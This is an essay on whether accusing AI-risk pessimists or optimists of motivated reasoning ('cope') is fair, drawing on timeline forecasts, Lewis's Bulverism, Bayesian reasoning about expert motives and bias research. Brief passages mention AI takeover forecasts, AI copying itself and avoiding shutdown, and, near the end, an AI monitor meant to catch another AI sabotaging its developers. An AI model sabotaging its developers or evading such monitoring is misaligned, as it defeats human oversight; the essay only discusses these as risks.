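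By late 2026, AI technology no longer looks as it did in 2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found in February that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, and in July they raised this to about 75%. METR, which measures AI abilities, then estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that this put the speed-up due to AI five months ahead of the scenario. The estimate is rough, and METR wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, but even the low end would be an acceleration.

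Lifland's team now expects a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows AI development. They mean, roughly, that a company would rather have AI researchers alone than the world's best human researchers without AI. Others have also become more alarmed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reported that Paul Christiano, who had earlier put the total risk at 10–20%, was warning of a possible AI takeover within six to twelve months and calling for a pause.

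Valentine's theory also predicts growing alarm, so the alarm alone doesn't refute it. But if the alarm were looping, the predicted catastrophe should stay about the same distance away, and these forecasts have moved in both directions. Kokotajlo's timelines lengthened by about a year up to mid-2025. Then his median date for AI that could replace a company's programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead shortened their timelines slightly again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

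That looks more like people responding to evidence than like a loop. But it doesn't show that the pessimists are right. Fast progress is weak evidence about how superintelligence will behave if slow progress would have been too.

### "I would love to be wrong"

Pessimists often answer such theories by saying they would love to be wrong, and Kokotajlo seems to have meant it. In the 2025 discussion, Valentine asked whether the scenario's authors had believed their own date or had wanted to scare people. Kokotajlo said he had thought the timeline was that short. He had since moved his 50% mark to the end of 2028, and he said it had been "really nice, psychologically", to see his timelines lengthen again, which they hadn't done between 2020 and 2024. Someone who needed doom to be near wouldn't be expected to move the date back and enjoy doing so.

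However, the Effective Altruism Forum writer Violet Hour thinks pessimists would welcome only one of the two ways they could be wrong. They would gladly learn that things turned out well even though their forecast was reasonable at the time. It's less clear that they would welcome proof that the forecast had been unreasonable, since that could mean their projects were less worthwhile than they thought, or the community they admire was less effective. Such proof would hurt most if they prided themselves on reasoning well. Someone replied that a pessimist's reputation or career can also depend on their belief in doom.

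Kokotajlo's relief was about the first kind of news. His timelines had lengthened, but nobody had shown that his original reasoning was bad, so we can't infer from his remark how he would react if someone did. He also graded his own predictions in public, which is better evidence because he risked embarrassment. But a grade mostly measures whether predictions came true, and a badly reasoned forecast can come true by luck.

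Violet Hour didn't claim that pessimists make more errors than other people. Optimists may find it harder to change their minds, because a pessimist who wants to survive has a reason to hope they were wrong, whereas an optimist can hope both to survive and to have been right.

### Why alarming forecasts spread

One version of the charge does not depend on claims about anyone's psychology. Suppose five honest forecasters expect AGI in 2028, 2031, 2034, 2037 and 2040. If people mostly share the two earliest forecasts because they're the most startling, the public will think experts expect AGI around 2029 or 2030, although the average of all five is 2034. This selective sharing biases the public's impression even if all five forecasters are calm and careful.

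The reception of *AI 2027* fits this. It had a polished website, and somebody made a video about it. The title named the year its authors thought most likely for AGI, but they noted in a footnote that their medians, the dates by which they gave AGI a 50% chance, were somewhat later. In November 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues added a more prominent note "to prevent misunderstandings". Valentine himself had got the wrong impression, telling Habryka that almost everything he heard was about AGI in the next few years and that he hadn't known so many forecasts were later.

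Habryka agreed that coverage favoured very short timelines, but thought this was justified because those are the cases in which people would have to act now. Another commenter replied that this isn't why short forecasts spread, so the bias is unlikely to be the right size. A careful reader would first correct for the bias, then decide how much extra attention the urgent cases deserve. Habryka said he would be excited to help people produce something like *AI 2027* for longer timelines.

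Valentine applied the same idea to the developer who had called 2028 a terrible year for changing his mind. The developer had also called aligned superintelligence "straight-up copium" and said that one clever insight would close at least half the remaining distance to AGI, but he wouldn't say what the insight was in case someone used it. Valentine answered that he couldn't tell whether this was an honest report of a good argument or an idea that had spread because it was frightening, so he would file it under "maybe". One reader preferred this to the trauma theory because Valentine was describing what he could and couldn't tell, and making fewer claims about other people's psychology.

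This explanation also has limits. Another commenter noted that it can explain why people shared *AI 2027* but not why its authors made those predictions. Promises of salvation may spread just as easily as warnings of doom. Nobody in the discussion had measured how widely moderate forecasts spread compared with extreme ones.

### A complaint about evidence

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* mainly criticizes pessimists' evidence, though its title makes it easy to mistake for another attack on their motives. Barnett and colleagues published it on the website of the company Mechanize in November 2025, in reply to critics who said that their work would destroy the world. They argued that if a prediction of doom fits whatever current AI systems do, no observation can count against it. That would be a problem even if the person making the prediction were cheerful and had nothing to gain. One reader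 objected that they accepted only empirical evidence, a move that Yudkowsky had anticipated years earlier.

Valentine similarly complained that a forecast nobody could check for at least a decade was starting to sound "an awful lot like astrology". But his own theory is no easier to check, because he expected people driven by old pain to find their arguments for doom reasonable.

Ege Erdil, one of the essay's three authors, debated Kokotajlo in November 2026. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development, would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. They agreed that this wasn't a huge difference and that the world needed a plan either way. They disagreed about how well such systems would treat people, and about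 how much it matters that current ones mostly seem nice.

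## When a claim about motives counts as evidence

In a 1941 essay, C. S. Lewis imagined doing his accounts and concluding that he had a large balance at the bank. He wrote that someone who suspected him of wishful thinking couldn't settle the matter by studying his psychology and would have to work through the sum. If the sum was wrong, they could then look for the psychological cause of the mistake. Lewis had met so many people who skipped this check that he invented the word "Bulverism" for the habit.

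Futility Closet (2023) reprints Lewis's account of the name "Bulverism". Lewis's fictional Ezekiel Bulver was five when he heard his father say that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother answered, "Oh you say that because you are a man." Bulver concluded that he could assume an opponent was wrong and go straight to explaining the error. But his father's claim was true, and his being a man had no bearing on that.

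Lewis accepted that every belief has causes. In a passage quoted in a reader's comment on A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017), he called a reason a special kind of cause. He complained that Bulverists claim to have reasons for their own beliefs but attribute their opponents' beliefs only to causes.

### Was Valentine's theory Bulverism?

A LessWrong reader made this complaint about Valentine's suggestion that pain from infancy drives much of the talk of doom. Another reader wrote out the fallacy step by step. One person makes an argument. A second person assumes it must be wrong because of something about the first, such as a motive or social identity, and concludes that the argument fails. In the reader's example, the argument was the case in *AI 2027* for a possible takeover by 2030, and the supposed reason to dismiss it was the trauma Valentine had proposed.

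The reader thought Valentine went further by implying that traumatized people can't judge their own argument either. To the reader, this seemed close to gaslighting, or manipulating people into doubting their own perceptions, even if Valentine meant well. The reader also pointed out that people outside LessWrong expect danger from AI, and that what happened to people on LessWrong can't make those outsiders' arguments wrong.

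Valentine was fairly sure he wasn't doing this. He hoped people could say in advance what they would expect to see if he was roughly right, and what they would expect if he was wrong, and then check. He would still point out when a supposed counterexample fitted his theory, but he said this was to make a real refutation possible.

That answers part of the complaint. A Bulverist assumes that the opponent is wrong, whereas Valentine accepted that some of the danger was real and offered a date for checking. But his proposed sign, whether January 2028 feels much like 2025, mostly tests forecasts about AI, and his theory is about people. Forecasters could be right or wrong about 2028 whether they had happy childhoods or were badly traumatized. To test the theory, he would need a sign that depends on the trauma, such as whether treating people's distress changes their beliefs, which a reader had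 suggested.

### What a motive does to testimony

The reader who wrote out the fallacy correctly said that an argument's truth doesn't depend on who makes it. But few people can check every argument about AI, so they also rely on what experts tell them, and how much they should trust an expert depends on who that expert is.

Suppose you think a new safety method has a 50% chance of working, and you ask an expert who would endorse it 80% of the time if it works and 20% of the time if it doesn't. Out of 100 such methods, 50 would work, and the expert would endorse 40 of those, along with 10 of the 50 that don't work. So 40 of the 50 endorsements go to methods that work, and hearing one should raise your estimate to 80%.

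Now suppose the expert's career depends on the method, and they would endorse it 90% of the time whether or not it works. Of 50 methods that work and 50 that don't, they would endorse 45 of each, so your estimate that this one works should stay at 50%. The motive makes the endorsement uninformative, but it isn't evidence that the method fails. An endorsement would count against the method only if the expert endorsed bad methods more often than good ones, and wanting a method to work doesn't normally have that effect.

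Many experts are probably somewhere in between. If an expert would endorse 95% of the working methods and 60% of the others, their endorsement should raise your estimate to about 61%. If they decline, your estimate should fall to about 11%, compared with 20% if the first expert declined. People are right to take notice when someone speaks against their own interest. Similarly, if a pessimist's reputation depends on alarm, their warnings would tell you less than other people's, and their reassurance would tell you more.

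An accuser therefore needs some reason to think that someone would make a claim even if it were false. Showing that the person wants the claim to be true is not enough.

Motive matters less once you can check the argument directly. If the expert publishes a test of the method and you rerun it, you'll get the same result whoever designed it. But the expert's motive could still have affected what they chose to publish. If they ran ten tests and reported only the one that passed, the result is real but gives a misleading picture of the method, so it's reasonable to ask what other tests they ran.

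### When Alexander would allow an accusation of bias

Scott Alexander thinks most accusations of bias are unproductive. In Slate Star Codex's *Caution On Bias Arguments* (2019), he pointed out that people could accuse him of a conservative bias, as a well-off straight white man, or a liberal one, as a college-educated atheist Jewish psychiatrist in the San Francisco Bay Area. People can think of a bias for either side of any issue, and they mostly worry about biases that work against their own side.

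It often isn't clear whom to distrust. In a debate about cutting teachers' pay, a teacher has more at stake than a plumber but may also be better informed. Similarly, an engineer at an AI company has a salary to protect but also sees the systems up close.

Alexander also asked what the accused person is supposed to do. That person can examine an opinion, find that it still seems right, and be unable to tell which part of his upbringing produced it. He could then drop an opinion he still believes, keep it and feel guilty, or accuse the accuser of something similar.

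He allowed some exceptions. It's fair to mention a bias if it will surprise the listener, as when the company that makes a drug also ran the study showing that it works. It's also fair if someone has measured the bias, or if a less biased source is available. Friends who trust each other can raise the subject in private, and people should always look for their own biases.

"That's cope" usually fails the three tests that apply in public. Optimists already know they would rather not believe in extinction, so they learn little from the accusation. Nobody has measured how far that wish moves their estimates, though Arnold's puzzle exercise was a small attempt at something similar. It's also hard to find a neutral party, since the question of extinction affects everyone. An undisclosed payment from an AI company would be different, because it would be surprising and easy to verify.

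One of Alexander's readers suggested a more useful kind of accusation, which picks out a specific factual claim and points to a source the other person may have missed. The reader thought people would probably ignore being told "you only believe that because of who you are" but might look at a report.

Pronin's *Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment* reviews evidence that people recognize bias in others, and even overestimate it, but miss it in themselves. One reason is that they look for it in their own thoughts, but bias tends to operate outside awareness. So an optimist who looks inward and finds no wishful thinking, or a pessimist who finds no attachment to doom, may still have it.

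Alexander's own method depends less on introspection. He suspected he was biased against communism because many communists he'd met had tried to hurt him, so he looked for good communist books and arguments. Optimists and pessimists could likewise seek out each other's most detailed work.

### Sabien's guideline and the case against silence

Duncan Sabien wrote *Basics of Rationalist Discourse* (2023), a set of guidelines for LessWrong, after listing about a dozen people he considered unusually good at discussion and noting what they did differently. In the tenth and last guideline, he asks people to hold themselves to "the absolute highest standard" when they describe what is going on in someone else's mind.

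Sabien opposed a blanket ban on such descriptions. People sometimes lie or misunderstand their own minds, and an outsider may see this more clearly. But he thought that people who feel attacked start defending themselves, which makes it very hard to keep the discussion productive. So he advised accusers to admit that what they're saying is rude, quote whatever made them suspect it, and name a fair test that would change their minds. In another guideline, he recommended having a second explanation ready, by asking what you would think was happening if you knew your first explanation was wrong.

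Others doubted that good manners have much to do with finding the truth. Rob Bensinger's own list, *Elements of Rationalist Discourse* (2023), included a rule of goodwill that favors civility. The LessWrong writer Zack Davis asked why a less civil discussion should be more likely to reach wrong answers. One commenter replied that most people hear disagreement as hostility and then treat arguments as weapons. Another was tired of having to soften remarks, since anyone who calls something insane is obviously giving their own opinion.

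On that view, "that sounds like cope to me" is no better than "that's cope". This is right in one respect, because the softer wording, unlike the quotations and fair test that Sabien asked for, gives the accused nothing more to check. Davis had begun a comment on a draft of Sabien's guidelines with "This is insane". He later apologized for the comment and agreed that it hadn't achieved his goals.

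A LessWrong commenter with years of research on cognitive biases argued against keeping quiet about motives. The commenter believed that motivated reasoning is everywhere, has large effects and mostly goes unrecognized, so a group that is too polite to mention it ends up with a distorted view of the debate. Because accusing only one side could polarize people, the commenter suggested always naming the other side's motives too, such as pessimists' loyalty to their group and wish to be proved right.

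But the commenter, who was worried about AI, added that most pessimists are also technology enthusiasts who would love to find that AI was safe to build. The commenter concluded that motivated reasoning seems to push harder towards optimism, on average. That may be true, but it's also what Alexander would expect someone worried about AI to conclude, so naming both sides' motives doesn't guarantee a fair comparison.

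Kumar, Themelis and colleagues, a group of academics and students, described motives on both sides in a 2026 essay about present-day AI. They wrote that AI executives profit when people believe the hype, and that academics, writers and artists feel threatened by the technology and so accept weak arguments against it. They included themselves among the people under pressure, and said that these motives didn't refute anyone's arguments. They then examined the arguments themselves, including the claim that chatbots are an environmental disaster. They estimated that a year of heavy use emits about 11 kg of carbon dioxide, compared with 14 tonnes for everything an average American does in a year.

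Lewis would have wanted the essay to present its figures before discussing the critics' psychology, because readers who have just been told that critics are anxious and angry may not consider their arguments fairly. Still, anyone can skip the opening and check the figures. The group also ended the essay with criticisms of AI that they took more seriously, including mass unemployment and human extinction.

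### What accusations of bias do to people

Psychologists have tested some of the claims behind this advice, though not in debates about AI. In *When disagreement gets ugly* (2008), Kennedy and Pronin reported a spiral in which people who disagree see each other as biased, act in ways that escalate the conflict, and then seem even more biased to each other.

Psychology in Action's *Biased About Biases* describes the experiments, including one set in which participants considered a university president's explanation of her position on affirmative action. The more they disagreed with her, the more biased they thought she was, and how extreme her position was made no significant difference. In another experiment, participants said how they would deal with a senator who opposed them on an issue they cared about. Nearly everyone preferred to cooperate, but those who read that the senator was prone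 to bias were more inclined to attack the senator's credibility than those who read that the senator was objective.

If people tend to see bias in whoever disagrees with them, an accuser would probably feel sure that an opponent was coping even if the opponent had reasoned well. That feeling is therefore weak evidence on its own.

Accusations about motives can still persuade an audience. Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018), in *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, tested 439 college students and then 199 American adults. They used scientific claims that were invented or likely to be unfamiliar, so that participants wouldn't already have firm opinions. In one, a Dr. Martinez claimed that a chemical in a foot powder lowers the risk of some cancers. Some participants then read that his research had no control group. Others read that the powder's manufacturer had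 paid him as a consultant for more than eight years, or that many researchers in his field considered him sloppy.

Participants rated each claim on a six-point scale. Among the students, criticism of the research lowered support by an average of 0.63 points, and a conflict of interest lowered it by 0.59. Among the adults, the drops were 0.57 and 0.83, but the difference between the two effects wasn't statistically significant in either group. Neither calling the scientist sloppy nor saying that his degree came from a university with low standards had a significant effect.

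It made sense for participants to lower their ratings when they learned about the payments, because they couldn't check the foot powder themselves and had only Dr. Martinez's word. But it is worrying that a possible motive lowered ratings about as much as an actual flaw in the research. Barnes and colleagues didn't test an accusation like "he believes this because it comforts him". An accusation of cope is about motive, like the conflict of interest, but it is also vague and hard to verify, like the sloppiness remark, so it might persuade people or have no effect.

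If an accusation of "cope" or "hopium" persuades onlookers but makes the accused more combative, someone who cares mainly about the onlookers has a reason to keep making it. Nobody seems to have measured both effects in the same debate.

### Experts who argued for eight weeks

If motives are a poor explanation for disagreement about AI, something else should explain why it lasts. For *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 22 people who disagreed strongly and had them work together for eight weeks in 2023. The 11 "concerned" participants were all experts in relevant fields. Nine of the 11 skeptics were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions.

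The median skeptic initially put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100 at 0.10%, and the median concerned participant put it at 25%. After the skeptics had worked a median of 80 hours and the concerned group 31, the medians were 0.12% and 20%. Part of this small change came from events outside the discussions. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates credited the attention that AI risk had begun to get from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4.

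Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so they hadn't simply failed to understand each other. They also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether evaluators would find AI systems with dangerous abilities such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. But the researchers calculated that the answer would, on average, narrow a typical gap of 22.7 percentage points only to about 21.5.

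Rosenberg and colleagues found that much of the disagreement came from different starting points. The skeptics assumed the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals after humans arrived, and gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments. People with such different assumptions can honestly disagree about the same evidence. The researchers mentioned motivated reasoning as another possible influence but didn't measure it, so their results don't rule it out.

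The skeptics' other forecasts make the charge of cope look less plausible, at least for them, because they show that the skeptics could imagine AI going badly. They gave a median 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a huge fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years, compared with the concerned group's 40%. They also expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future, though in 2450 rather than the concerned group's 2045. Someone could still find the later date comforting.

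The study found some evidence of social influence. For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. This could reflect conformity, which would support the charge of group loyalty. The researchers thought it more likely that participants trusted their peers' reasoning and would take a change of mind as a sign of surprising new information.

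The study included only 22 people, chosen because they disagreed, so it can't show how common any of this is. Opinion and profession also overlapped almost completely, so it's hard to separate being worried about AI from being an AI expert. Neither profession is obviously the less biased source that Alexander asked for. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* later compared superforecasters with experts on short-term questions from an earlier project and found them about equally accurate overall.

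### Rewriting "that's cope"

Suppose a researcher plans to have one AI system monitor another and stop it from sabotaging its developers' work. The plan works only if the monitor catches at least nine in ten attempts. The researcher thinks there's a 70% chance that it will, and someone replies, "That's cope."

The researcher now has to guess what the objection is. A more useful reply would be: "Your plan depends on the monitor catching nine in ten attempts. You think that's 70% likely. I'd say 20%, because the monitor is weaker than the system it's watching. People who didn't build the monitor could design 200 new attempts. If it catches 180, I'll accept the assumption for systems like these." This follows Bensinger's advice to separate what someone said from what you infer about them, and to point out ways to test a claim. Passing wouldn't show that the monitor could handle a much more capable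 system.

A critic who also suspects a motive, and has a reason to, could add: "Last month you gave this plan a 30% chance. Then your other plan fell through, and now you say 70%. It's rude to suggest it, but did you change your mind because you needed this one to work? If you saw a new result in between, show me and I'll drop the suggestion."

The two messages need separate tests. The researcher could have been coping, or could have had good reasons for the estimate, whether the monitor catches all 200 attempts or misses half of them. The researcher can also run the first test and fix the plan without answering the second message.
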